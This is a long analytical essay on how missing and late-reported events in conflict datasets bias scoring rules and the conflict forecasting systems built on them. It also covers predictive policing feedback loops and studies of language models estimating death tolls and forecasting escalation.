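The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This guarantee applies to the recorded outcome, so when many events go unreported, a forecaster who knows the exact risk can score much worse than one who tosses a coin. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth, and can favour the worse forecaster of the truth.

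Ferro also notes that changes in data quality can mask changes in skill. If the remote district gets a phone mast and p rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the score of an unchanged forecast of 0.865 falls from 0.419 to 0.139. An evaluator would probably credit the model for the improvement. Comparisons between places have a similar problem. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), a proper score does not guarantee a correct ranking when forecasts are scored against outcomes with different amounts of noise.

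Missing events make forecasts look more accurate in most of the world, because most grid cells have few attacks. In a cell that averages one attack every five months, a forecaster who always predicts zero gets a score of 0.165 (lower is better) if the dataset records each attack with probability p = 0.9, and 0.058 if p = 0.3. The second score looks far better only because the dataset missed more attacks.

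Ferro defines corrected scores that, on average, equal the score a forecast would get against the truth. For records that miss violence and never invent it, that requirement leaves the score for a month without recorded violence at f². The score for a month with recorded violence becomes

[(1 − f)² − (1 − s)f²] / s

where s is the share of violent months in which the dataset shows violence. In the remote district s is 0.451/0.865, or 0.52, and the correction restores the true scores of 0.117 and 0.288. It needs a value for s, though, and the records alone do not provide one. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, build on Ferro's work and mostly treat errors that scatter measurements around the true value. That describes a wrong death toll better than an attack with no record at all.

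### When the detection probability changes

So far p has differed between places but stayed the same over time. If p changes over time, the recorded data show a trend even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, if the remote district gets a local radio station and p rises from 0.3 to 0.9, recorded attacks triple within a month, and a model built to detect escalation will flag the district. ACLED's new source for Togo had a similar effect, roughly tripling the number of recorded events from May 2024 onward, regardless of what happened on the ground.

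When the probability p that an event is reported falls, the data can show a fall in violence that didn't happen. *Why Just Counting the Dead in Syria Won’t Bring Them Justice* (Ball, 2016) compares recorded killings in two Syrian provinces with estimates of all killings, which Ball's colleagues at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group made from the overlap between several lists. In Homs, the records and the estimates rose and fell together between December 2012 and March 2013. In Hama, where rebel forces began a major push in mid-December, recorded killings fell from December to January while the estimated total rose. Ball suggests that observers may have been unable to reach the area, or that secret executions increased. The estimates have wide margins of error, but if they are right, a model trained on the records from Hama would learn that killings fall after an offensive begins.

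Slower changes in reporting are harder to notice. Price and Ball mention media fatigue, the tendency of outlets to lose interest in a long war. If a war has a steady 20 attacks a month while the reporting probability p drifts from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected number of recorded attacks falls from 12 to 6 a month. A model trained on several such wars will learn that wars fade by themselves and will forecast a decline in the next one.

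p is always lowest for the most recent period, because new events take time to enter a dataset. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday for eleven months to see when each event first appeared. The version of 30 June 2024 had 445 events for the week of 17 June. By December, the same week had 870. A model trained on the settled data and then given the June version would receive only about half of the latest week's events, and would treat the shortfall as a decline in violence.

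Deadlier events appear in the data sooner. Events take longer to appear in countries with more government censorship, and longer in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair, than in democracies. False calm is therefore likely to last longest in places that are already hard to monitor. Razakason and colleagues note that the problem affects only real-time work, because most of the missing events have been added by the time researchers look back. For the same reason, testing a system on today's version of past data will not reveal the problem.

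### When missing events do little harm

If p stays constant within a place and the user wants to know how much violence will rise or fall, then p cancels:

(L₂ × p) / (L₁ × p) = L₂ / L₁

If the share of attacks that gets recorded stays constant, recorded attacks double when actual attacks double. Price and Ball state the same condition for comparing months. If a project documents 60 percent of killings in both March and April, the comparison is sound, even though both totals are too low.

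The result holds for average counts but not for yes-or-no outcomes. When attacks in the remote district rise from one a month to two, the actual chance of a violent month rises from 0.63 to 0.86, a ratio of 1.4. The recorded chance rises from 0.26 to 0.45, a ratio of 1.7. The smaller recorded counts are also noisier. If attacks double from two to four a month, there is a 27 percent chance that a complete record of the two months shows no increase. When p is 0.3, that chance is 49 percent.

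Detection can vary between places without distorting a model's estimated effects, as long as the variation is unrelated to violence and to the model's features. The log of the recorded rate is log L + log p, where L is the true rate of attacks and p is the probability that an attack is recorded. If log p is unrelated to poverty, for instance, it only adds noise and lowers the general level, and a count model will still estimate the right ratio of attack rates between poor and rich districts. Forecasts of the number of attacks will be too low everywhere, and some pairs of districts will be ranked in the wrong order by chance. The condition that detection be unrelated to the features is hard to satisfy, because most features in conflict models, such as population, distance to the capital and regime type, also affect reporting.

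Missing events are fairly unlikely to change a yes-or-no label in a major war. If there are 20 attacks in a month and each independently has a 30 percent chance of being recorded, the chance that at least one reaches the dataset is 99.9 percent. Missing events do the most damage to labels where there are only one or two attacks a month, as is usually the case at the start of a new conflict.

### Whether forecasts make the records worse

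Research on predictive policing software, which recommends where police should patrol, has shown how forecasts can distort the data that later forecasts depend on. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic population. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

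Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm published by the company PredPol on the police records. The algorithm uses only past recorded crimes, and it mostly picked areas that were already overrepresented in those records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. This is the same label problem as in the two districts, and it occurs even when predictions don't affect later records.

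One simulation of a predictive policing algorithm added 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, then fed the result back into the algorithm. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. The 20 percent was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions for police.

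Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the effect with a model of one police officer and two areas. The officer has an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. An area with more balls gets more visits, which add more balls. If a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer ends up going only to the second area. Both figures are accurate, so the error comes entirely from the officer not visiting the first area.

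Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because the reports come in no matter where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues tested the model with estimated rates of drug use from Oakland, comparing the two areas with the most recorded crime. The top area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but it received all of them when only the officer's own discoveries counted. Their formula gives it about 60 percent if discoveries and residents' reports have equal weight, and 57 percent if discoveries have only a tenth of the weight. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which later simulated policing in Baltimore, lists as a limitation that the direction of the bias might even flip over longer periods.

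#### Does conflict monitoring have such a loop?

A runaway feedback loop requires a forecast that determines where people look for violence and a model that trains mainly on what they find there. A police department meets both conditions because it follows the forecast and writes the records. Most conflict data comes from reporters, residents and human rights groups, who do not rely on a forecast to decide where to go. UCDP also adds sources where news agency coverage looks thin, which works against a loop.

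The urn model suggests that it would matter little if a small part of the recorded violence depended on forecasts. But that calculation assumes that the independent reports reflect the true rates, which they do not in conflict data. The first part of the Oakland study, in which an algorithm reproduces biased records, is therefore the better guide to conflict forecasting.

Funding could still create a slower feedback loop. For *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 managers and analysts who worked on the humanitarian response in Yemen, and examined 47 reports and datasets. They describe a cycle in which donors pay for data on their own priorities, and the data then strengthen the case for those priorities. There is little evidence about subjects such as sexual violence and the recruitment of children by armed groups because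 nobody funds its collection, and the lack of evidence keeps these subjects underfunded. One interviewee said that food assessments in one year covered only the southern provinces, where about 30 percent of the population lived, because the authorities in the north blocked them.

This is the closest real case to feedback in conflict monitoring, but it involved no forecasting model, and interviews cannot show how large the effect was. A forecast could become part of such a cycle if donors used it to decide where to pay for local monitors. The feedback would be most direct if one organisation both forecast and observed violence. For example, a peacekeeping mission might send patrols wherever its model predicted violence, then train the model on the patrol logs.

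To correct for that situation, Ensign and colleagues propose that before training, the mission discard some of the incidents its patrols found, and discard more of them in places where the model was more likely to send a patrol. A mission could do this because it would know how it had assigned its patrols, but nobody has an equivalent log of where reporters went. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the remedy may fail if observers do not discover violence at its true rate, which is likely in a village where residents are afraid to talk to a patrol.

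## Forecasting systems in use and the data they receive

Several organisations publish regular forecasts of violence, and governments and aid agencies use them to decide where to direct attention and money. The systems differ in what they forecast and how far ahead, but their developers all train and test them on recorded violence.

| System | What it forecasts | Conflict data it learns from | Where reporting problems enter |
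|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS (PRIO and Uppsala University) | Deaths in state-based conflict, by month, up to 36 months ahead | UCDP and ACLED | Missing, late and vaguely dated deaths |
| conflictforecast.org | Outbreaks and intensity of violence over the next 3 or 12 months | UCDP, plus millions of news articles | Missing deaths, censorship, changes in news volume |
| Center for Crisis Early Warning, Munich | The full range of possible death counts per grid cell, up to a year ahead | UCDP, through data that VIEWS supplies | Missing deaths in labels and features |
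| CAST (ACLED) | Number of violent events, up to six months ahead | ACLED | Late events, gained or lost sources |
| Global Conflict Risk Index (European Commission) | Risk of violent conflict in a country over the next one to four years | Recorded conflict deaths | Missing deaths in labels, unreliable national statistics |

### VIEWS

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast deaths in state-based conflict "as reported by" UCDP, so a team that forecast the true number of deaths would lose points wherever UCDP had missed some. VIEWS forecasts cover the whole world at the country level, and Africa and the Middle East at the grid level. The system's core models rely heavily on UCDP and ACLED, according to Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), who work on it.

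Recorded violence also supplies the most useful features. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) includes earlier deaths in every model because they are a strong predictor. The report also shows how vague dates can distort the data. UCDP recorded about 48,000 deaths on the Ethiopia-Eritrea border from January to June 2000 but could not date each battle from its sources. The ViEWS software assigned all the deaths to June. Spread evenly, they would have come to 8,000 a month, but the model received five months with none of these deaths and then one of the deadliest months since 1990. The software produced false spikes for Syria in a similar way. The team found both problems itself and planned to fix them in the next version.

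Organisations such as the UN and national governments include VIEWS forecasts in their own monitoring tools. Håvard Hegre, who leads the project, said in a PRIO release that the forecasts can help people on the ground direct attention and resources to where they are likely to be needed most. Hegre and colleagues say it is more realistic for users to reduce the consequences of a war than to prevent one.

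That is a reasonable use if the errors are similar everywhere. But suppose an agency divides its budget between the connected and remote districts from the earlier example in proportion to forecast attacks. The connected district would get three quarters of the money, although both have the same number of attacks. Such a decision can reinforce itself, much like the cycle of donor spending and data that Paulus and colleagues describe in Yemen.

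### conflictforecast.org

*Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that forecasts conflict from past deaths and the content of the news. It covers more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells. The national models forecast the chance of at least one death, the chance of an "armed conflict" (0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month), and the number of deaths per person. The death counts include all three of UCDP's types of violence, so they include massacres of civilians, which the VIEWS forecasts do not count.

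UCDP's monthly Candidate data supply the labels. The dataset lists only events, so the developers enter a zero for every country or cell without one. For the grid, they also drop events that UCDP could not locate to at least the district level. This avoids concentrating vaguely reported attacks at the centre of a province, but it leaves a zero in the cell where the attack took place. Both the added zeros and the dropped events make remote cells look safer than they are.

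The text comes from the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the Associated Press, BBC Monitoring and LatinNews. BBC Monitoring supplied about 70 percent of the articles that the topic model used in 2023, so its editorial decisions strongly affect the model's input. The developers added LatinNews because BBC Monitoring concentrates on Asia and Africa. The topic model sorts the articles into 15 topics by which words appear together. The forecasting model then receives the total amount of news for each country and each topic's share of it.

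To smooth out monthly noise, the system keeps a running total of the number of words, in which each month counts 80 percent as much as the one after it:

W(T) = w(T) + 0.8 w(T−1) + 0.8² w(T−2) + ...

Here w is the amount of news in a month. The topic shares use the same weights, so months with more news count for more. If the amount of news is steady, the newest month has a weight of 20 percent. If a blackout cuts that month's news by 90 percent, its weight falls to 0.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 2 percent. Suppose the topic about fighting normally makes up 10 percent of the news and jumps to 60 percent. With normal coverage, the smoothed share would rise from 10 to 20 percent. During the blackout it would rise only to about 11 percent, or about 12 percent if every report that got out was about the fighting.

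The total amount of news could in principle help a model distinguish a peaceful country from one that nobody is reporting on. But the model is trained on recorded deaths, so where low news coverage coincides with few recorded deaths, it will learn to treat low coverage as a sign of safety.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the news is biased where governments censor the media, but cite an earlier study that found no obvious failure in forecasting "hard onsets", which are outbreaks after more than 60 months of peace. This is weak reassurance because the test includes only recorded outbreaks, and UCDP relies on some of the same outlets, including the Associated Press and BBC Monitoring. Sixty months of recorded peace may also include unrecorded attacks. If a country averages one deadly attack every six months and each has a 10 percent chance of being recorded, there is a 37 percent chance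 that none will be recorded in five years.

The published scores depend heavily on how much violence a country has already had. For armed conflict within 12 months, the model has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92 for all outbreaks and 0.85 for hard ones. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case with an outbreak a higher risk than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If users set the alarm threshold to catch a fifth of hard outbreaks, about 80 percent of the alarms are false. Some of these alarms may have been correct warnings of violence that nobody recorded, but the scores don't show whether this happened.

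### The Munich centre, CAST and the Commission's index

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) presents the VIEWS contest entry from the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the University of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces' university in Munich. The entry came first at the grid level. A classifier estimates the chance that a cell will have any recorded deaths in a month, and a second model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many. Together they produce 1,000 possible death counts for each cell and month. If the chance of any deaths is 5 percent, 950 of the counts are zero.

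Mittermaier and colleagues discuss reporting bias more openly than the other developers. They note that it affects both the outcome and the most important features, and that it is often hard to determine how much violence goes unreported. They chose the two-step design partly because events and deaths enter the data in different ways. The design lets the model treat zeros differently from positive counts, but the classifier still learns false zeros as peace.

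The main score in the contest is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's set of possible outcomes lies from the recorded one. Lower is better. A forecast that is certain of zero deaths gets a score equal to the number of recorded deaths. In 2019, the Munich model scored 12 percent better than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere, but in 2022, when recorded deaths were about ten times as high, it scored only 1 percent better. Across the six test years, the correlation between the model's average score and the number of recorded deaths was 0.99998, so the score is useful for comparing models within a year, but differences between years mostly reflect how many deaths UCDP recorded.

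CAST, ACLED's Conflict Alert System, forecasts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from ACLED's own counts, so it can pick up violence without deaths, which the UCDP-based systems leave out. It is also the most exposed to changes in ACLED's sources, such as the addition of one that roughly tripled the recorded events in Togo.

The Commission's index is the least sensitive to late reports because it relies on slow-moving national indicators. *Conflict Event Modelling* (Halkia, Ferri and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a model that supports the EU's conflict-prevention strategy. Its weak points are its labels, which leave out unrecorded deaths, and its indicators, because governments sometimes deliberately misreport economic and political data, as the Munich team points out.

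### What happens when forecasters add event data

If machine-coded events carry information that death counts lack, adding them should improve forecasts. Three experiments tested this, with mixed results.

#### The Commission's trial of GDELT and ICEWS

Halkia and colleagues wanted a monthly warning to complement the Commission's index. For each of 191 countries, they trained a neural network on the shares of different types of events in the news, such as protests, threats, aid and fighting. Each network forecast the next month's share of "material conflict", a category that includes police and military action as well as violence.

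Shares have an advantage over counts because a change that affects all news equally cancels out. If an outlet closes and every kind of event loses half its records, the shares stay the same. But a censor who suppresses only reports of violence still distorts the shares. Suppose a country has 400 cooperative events and 100 violent ones, all reported. If violence then doubles but the press can report only 40 percent of it, the recorded share of violence falls from 20 to about 17 percent.

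Forecasts based on GDELT had smaller errors than those based on ICEWS in all five countries with reported results. In Libya, for example, the typical error was 0.089 with GDELT and 0.215 with ICEWS. But each model forecast the share in its own dataset, so the comparison only shows that GDELT's series was easier to predict from its own past. This would be expected because GDELT is much larger, so chance moves its monthly share less.

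They also checked whether the system would have raised an alarm for five past upheavals. With unfiltered GDELT data it did so only for Libya in 2011, and with ICEWS data only for Nicaragua in 2018. When they kept only GDELT items with more than 100 mentions, it raised alarms for Libya, Egypt and Sudan. It raised none for the Maldives with either dataset. The test does not measure false alarms in calm countries, because all five cases were real upheavals.

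The filter removes duplicates and mistakes on the assumption that a real event should appear in more than one place. Halkia and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove important events where the government represses the local press and foreign media take little interest. They see a similar weakness in islands and small countries, where there is little news. Such a filter could improve forecasts on average while making them worse for closed countries.

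#### A graph network for Africa

Brandt, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Forecasting with Event Data and Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, forecast changes in state-based deaths for African grid cells one to six months ahead. A graph network combines each cell's history with that of its neighbours, so fighting in one cell can raise the forecast for the cells around it. They trained two such networks and a simpler random forest model, each once with 48 VIEWS features and once with those features plus ICEWS counts of 20 kinds of event. They tested the models on data from January 2018 to August 2020.

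Adding the ICEWS counts lowered the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) in 14 of 18 comparisons across three models and six distances into the future. The change in error ranged from a 20 percent reduction to a 7 percent increase. When the researchers removed groups of features one at a time, past violence mattered most and the ICEWS counts second.

Brandt and colleagues got different results with CRPS and concluded that one of the networks did better without the event data at every distance. They treat a higher CRPS as better, but their formula adds up squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, so lower should be better. Mittermaier and colleagues read the score that way. If lower is better, the event data improved that network at all six distances, and the simple random forest beat both networks almost everywhere. The evidence that event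 data harmed the forecasts is therefore weaker than the article suggests.

Even if ICEWS counts clearly improved forecasts of UCDP deaths, the improvement would be hard to interpret because both datasets draw on news reports. A rise in recorded threats may be an early sign of fighting, or it may mean that reporters have arrived, in which case more deaths will be recorded too. Either would improve the forecast score, but only an early sign of fighting would help someone trying to prevent a war.

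#### Machine-coded counts and wars between states

*Catching the trigger?* (Herlé, 2023), a Delft master's thesis, forecast military disputes between pairs of countries. The baseline models used 11 slow-moving features, such as whether the two countries share a border, and the expanded models added 268 monthly ICEWS counts. The labels came from the Correlates of War project's list of disputes, which researchers compile separately from ICEWS, so the features and labels did not share a coding system.

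| Forecast | Measure | Without ICEWS counts | With ICEWS counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute under way | F2 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| New dispute | F2 | 0.254 | 0.132 |
| New dispute | Average precision | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Level of escalation | F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. F1 balances missed disputes against false alarms, and F2 puts more weight on missed disputes. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds.

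Herlé concluded that the ICEWS counts added nothing, which is right for disputes already under way and for escalation. For new disputes, adding the counts raised average precision slightly and cut F2 by half, but the model was unusable with or without them. The best model with the counts missed 238 of 268 new disputes, in test data where new disputes were hundreds of times more common than in reality. Herlé suggests that simple monthly counts may be too crude, or that hundreds of noisy features obscured the useful ones. The result is a reason not to assume that more news data will help, but it is hard to extend to civil wars, where most events involve people who are not in any government.

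### Forecasting where and when

Forecasting systems are much better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence will break out there. Mittermaier and colleagues found this in their own forecasts, in which a cell's predicted risk varied far less from month to month than its recorded deaths did. They also cite Bazzi and colleagues, who modeled violence in Colombia and Indonesia, where local records are unusually detailed. Those models, which used two decades of data and hundreds of risk factors, reliably identified persistent hot spots a year ahead but did poorly on new outbreaks and escalations.

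Much of this persistence must be real, because armed groups hold territory and wars recur in the same places. But reporting is persistent too, because a district with a road, phone coverage and a radio station will usually still have them next year.

The earlier example of two districts with equal violence shows how much this could matter. The dataset shows violence in 83.5 percent of months in the connected district and in 45.1 percent in the remote one. A model that knows only which district is which, and always gives the connected one a higher risk, would have an area under the ROC curve of

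0.5 + (0.649 − 0.231) ÷ 2 = 0.71

where 0.649 is the connected district's share of the months with recorded violence and 0.231 is its share of the months without any. Against actual violence the same model would score 0.5, no better than guessing. It would also look exactly like the systems in use, with some skill at predicting places and none at predicting timing.

Violence could be recorded in the same places over time partly because reporting is concentrated there. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. conflictforecast.org reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for grid cells, from three months of live forecasts, which is far higher than reporting differences of this size could produce. Most grid cells are deserts, forests and peaceful farmland, and a model gets much of its score by giving them a low risk. Reporting bias is a greater concern for comparisons within a war zone,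 such as whether a remote district is safer than the town next to it, which are the comparisons an aid agency has to make.

### How late events reach ACLED

The newest data a forecaster receives are the least complete. Razakason and colleagues used their weekly copies of ACLED's African data to measure the reporting delay. They defined it as the number of weeks between an event and its first appearance in the data, with a minimum of one week. They could not use ACLED's own timestamp because it changes whenever someone edits the record.

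More than half of events appeared within two weeks and about 84 percent within 20 weeks, but only about 90 percent within 100 weeks, because ACLED sometimes adds years of old events at once. On 28 January 2025 it added 3,901 South Sudanese events from a single security company, all more than 40 weeks old. The researchers had counted 1,738 events there in all of 2023. They removed the largest of these batches and studied delays of up to 20 weeks.

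#### The hazard model

To find out what slows reporting down, the researchers asked the same question about every event each week: if it has not appeared yet, how likely is it to appear now? That probability is the *hazard*. An event that appears in week four contributes four rows to the data, with the outcomes no, no, no and yes. The model for event i in week t is

hazard(i, t) = 1 − exp(−exp(η))

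where η adds up the effects of the event's type, the number of weeks that have passed, and conditions in the country, such as censorship and population. The share of events that have appeared after d weeks follows from the hazards:

F(d) = 1 − (1 − hazard in week 1) × ... × (1 − hazard in week d)

Compared with closed autocracies, which hold no competitive elections, the estimated effect on η is −0.207 for electoral autocracies and +0.173 for democracies. If the hazard in a closed autocracy is 30 percent a week, 51 percent of its events have appeared after two weeks, compared with 44 percent in an otherwise similar electoral autocracy and 57 percent in a democracy. Internet access had a smaller effect in the expected direction, and a country's income made little difference once the model included the other factors.

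Protests appear in the data fastest, probably because their organisers want publicity. After adjusting for country conditions, battles and attacks on civilians appear most slowly. The newest data therefore contain too many protests relative to battles and attacks on civilians. If 70 percent of protests and 40 percent of attacks on civilians have appeared, attacks will make up only 36 percent of the recorded events for a week that had 100 of each.

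Events appear sooner in countries with more accumulated deaths and less government censorship, but later where journalists censor themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some stories out altogether, while freer media publish them after checking. Their method can't detect stories that never appear, so a country could seem to report quickly because only its easiest stories are published. They also left out countries with fewer than ten recorded events in 2023, including Eritrea, which had six and where the state suppresses journalism.

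Reporting delays can differ greatly even among countries with many events. In Sudan, most events appeared within five weeks, but some appeared only after about week 15. In Cameroon, an event that had not yet appeared was most likely to do so around week 13. Distance from the capital made almost no difference in Sudan, while in Cameroon reporting was slower about 250 km from the capital than nearer or farther away. A single correction for the whole continent would be wrong in both countries.

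#### What half a week's events do to a forecast

Take the week in 2024 whose count grew from 445 at the end of June to 870 by December. Suppose the true pattern was a steady 870 events a week, and a model forecasts next week's count by moving 80 percent of the way from the long-run average to the latest count:

870 + 0.8 × (445 − 870) = 530

The forecast is 39 percent too low, though nothing has changed on the ground. If the model continues in the same way, its forecast for four weeks ahead will still be 20 percent too low.

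An incomplete first count can hide a real escalation. If violence had risen by half, to 1,305 events, and the same share had appeared by the end of June, the first count would have been about 668. A model that compared it with the usual 870 would show a 23 percent fall. Violence would have to nearly double before the first count showed any increase.

Monthly systems are less affected by this, since most of a month's events are several weeks old by the time it ends. The VIEWS contest also left a gap between its data, which ran to April 2024, and its forecasts, which began in July. Neither monthly forecasting nor the gap solves the problem for April itself. For the contest's test years, the teams had UCDP's final data, but for the live forecasts they had to use Candidate data for 2024. The test scores were therefore based on more complete data than the live forecasts. The same is probably true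 of conflictforecast.org's simulated forecasts, which go back to 2010, years before UCDP published monthly data.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists face the same problem with disease cases, which reach health authorities days or weeks late. Their solution is *nowcasting*, which estimates the complete current count from an incomplete one, using how past counts grew. In its simplest form,

estimated total = events recorded so far ÷ F(d)

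where F(d) is the share of events that usually appear within d weeks. If 51 percent appear by the first count, a first count of 500 suggests a total of about 980.

The share has to be right for each country. Suppose Sudan and Cameroon each have 100 events in a week, but only 70 of Sudan's and 10 of Cameroon's appear at first. Dividing both initial counts by a continental average of 51 percent gives 137 for Sudan, which is too high, and 20 for Cameroon, which is still far too low.

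Dividing the count by the share of events reported so far also fails when the count is zero, as it usually is for a grid cell. A better method adds the events that have probably not appeared yet. If a cell normally has two attacks a month and 30 percent appear by the first count, another 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 attacks are expected, even when none has appeared. This method requires a good estimate of the cell's normal rate, which is hard to get in a place that has just become violent.

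A nowcast also assumes that reporting works as it did before. If an army cuts the phone network, far fewer events than usual appear in the first weeks, and the nowcast will wrongly indicate calm. It would not have predicted the 3,901 South Sudanese events either. Even a perfect nowcast estimates only what ACLED will eventually record.

No published study appears to have applied this method to conflict event data. Razakason and colleagues describe it as the natural next step but offer no correction. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, call their method nowcasting, but it forecasts deaths one to twelve months ahead from VIEWS data and does not estimate how many recent events are still missing. One reason may be that the method needs copies of the same dataset saved at different times, so anyone building a nowcast has to start saving ACLED's weekly releases, as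 Razakason and colleagues did.

### The test that nobody has published

The most direct way to measure how much reporting bias harms forecasts would be to train the same system once on the usual records and once on corrected ones, then score both versions against an independent record that neither had used. No such test appears to have been published. Herlé varied only the features and kept the labels the same, as did Brandt and colleagues. In the Commission's trial, switching from GDELT to ICEWS changed the labels as well, but Halkia and colleagues did not correct either dataset for missing events or score the forecasts against an independent record. Stundal and colleagues came closer in Colombia, where they scored models built on ICEWS and GED against CINEP's list, but they did not correct the data first.

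Such a test would be possible for attacks on troops, using military logs from Afghanistan, and for killings by the FARC, using CINEP's list. These records cover few places, and most are about wars that have since changed or ended, so a good result might not carry over to a new war.

Developers also have little incentive to run the test, because a forecast of the true risk can score worse against incomplete records, as the Brier scores for the remote district showed. A team that corrected its forecasts for missing deaths would probably have ranked lower in the VIEWS contest.

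## Language models as conflict analysts

Analysts can ask a language model how many people died in an attack or whether a war will get worse. They can also have it fill in event records from news reports, as coders at UCDP and ACLED do. Reporting bias affects these two uses differently. When the model answers from memory, its answer depends on what people had written about the war before the model's training ended, and in which language. When it reads reports, it can record only the attacks that somebody reported, with the details the source gave. A model that searches the web before answering can pick up bias in both ways.

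### Death tolls from memory

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from UCDP's data. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the date and place of each strike and asked how many people it had killed. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack.

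On average, the death toll was 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The percentages come from

difference = (Arabic figure − Hebrew figure) ÷ average of the two

so a difference of 34 percent means that the Hebrew figure is about 29 percent below the Arabic one. GPT-3.5 was also more likely in the attacker's language to answer that the strike had not happened, or to describe a different event. It did so 50 times in Hebrew and 7 times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish and never in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers described 13 Turkish soldiers dead in a cave. That story comes from February 2021, when the Kurdish armed group PKK killed 13 Turkish captives.

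Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, whose death counts agreed with UCDP's. GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages, so the higher ones were less accurate. They think the model had seen too little text about most individual strikes and supplied numbers from better-known attacks, which tend to be deadlier. For the Turkish strikes, there was almost no Turkish reporting of death tolls for the model to learn from. They found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes, and it gave one death where UCDP has five.

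An analyst who used such a model to fill gaps in a dataset would therefore miss some small strikes and overstate the death tolls of others. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, although GPT-4 gave precise figures less often. All the strikes came from UCDP, so somebody had reported each one. If nobody reports an attack, a model's training data contains no account of it in any language.

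### Media attention per event

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured how much English-language news there is for each recorded event in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026:

attention ratio = average monthly articles in GDELT ÷ average monthly events in ACLED

The ratio was 0.29 for Myanmar, 1.02 for South Sudan, 4.21 for Ukraine, 12.12 for Iran and 63.9 for Israel. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but also the most events.

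The ratio of articles to ACLED events is a rough measure of how much text a model could have learned from. ACLED misses more events where reporting is poor, so the gap between countries in articles per actual event is probably wider. The highest ratios are less reliable. Poland and Belarus have high ratios because they border a war and have almost no violence of their own. Israel's ratio may be inflated because ACLED lists Palestine separately, while many articles about the fighting in Gaza are also about Israel.

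Nemkova then tested whether two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, could forecast escalation. Each case covered one country over a 30-day period and counted as an escalation if the deaths recorded by ACLED exceeded 130 percent of their recent level. The test had 660 cases, 30 per country, and 132 of the cases were escalations. The models first received only the country's name and the dates. In a second round they also received ACLED's event counts for three earlier months.

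Nemkova compared the language models with a logistic regression that used eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths, and no information about the country. The simplest baseline predicted escalation every time. The table gives F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Least covered countries (53 of 210 cases escalated) | Middle group (74 of 330) | Most covered countries (5 of 120) | All cases |
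|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four most covered countries, missing all five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, probably because their training text covers countries unevenly, and that giving them more evidence with the question does not solve the problem.

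#### Whether coverage explains the scores

Forecasters in the first round could hardly have done more than sort countries, because anyone told only "Somalia" and a month has to give much the same answer every time, unless they remember that month. The regression also had the recent death counts. Sorting countries is a good strategy on this test, though. Someone who knew how often each country would escalate, and gave one fixed answer per country, could have scored 0.42, above the regression's 0.40.

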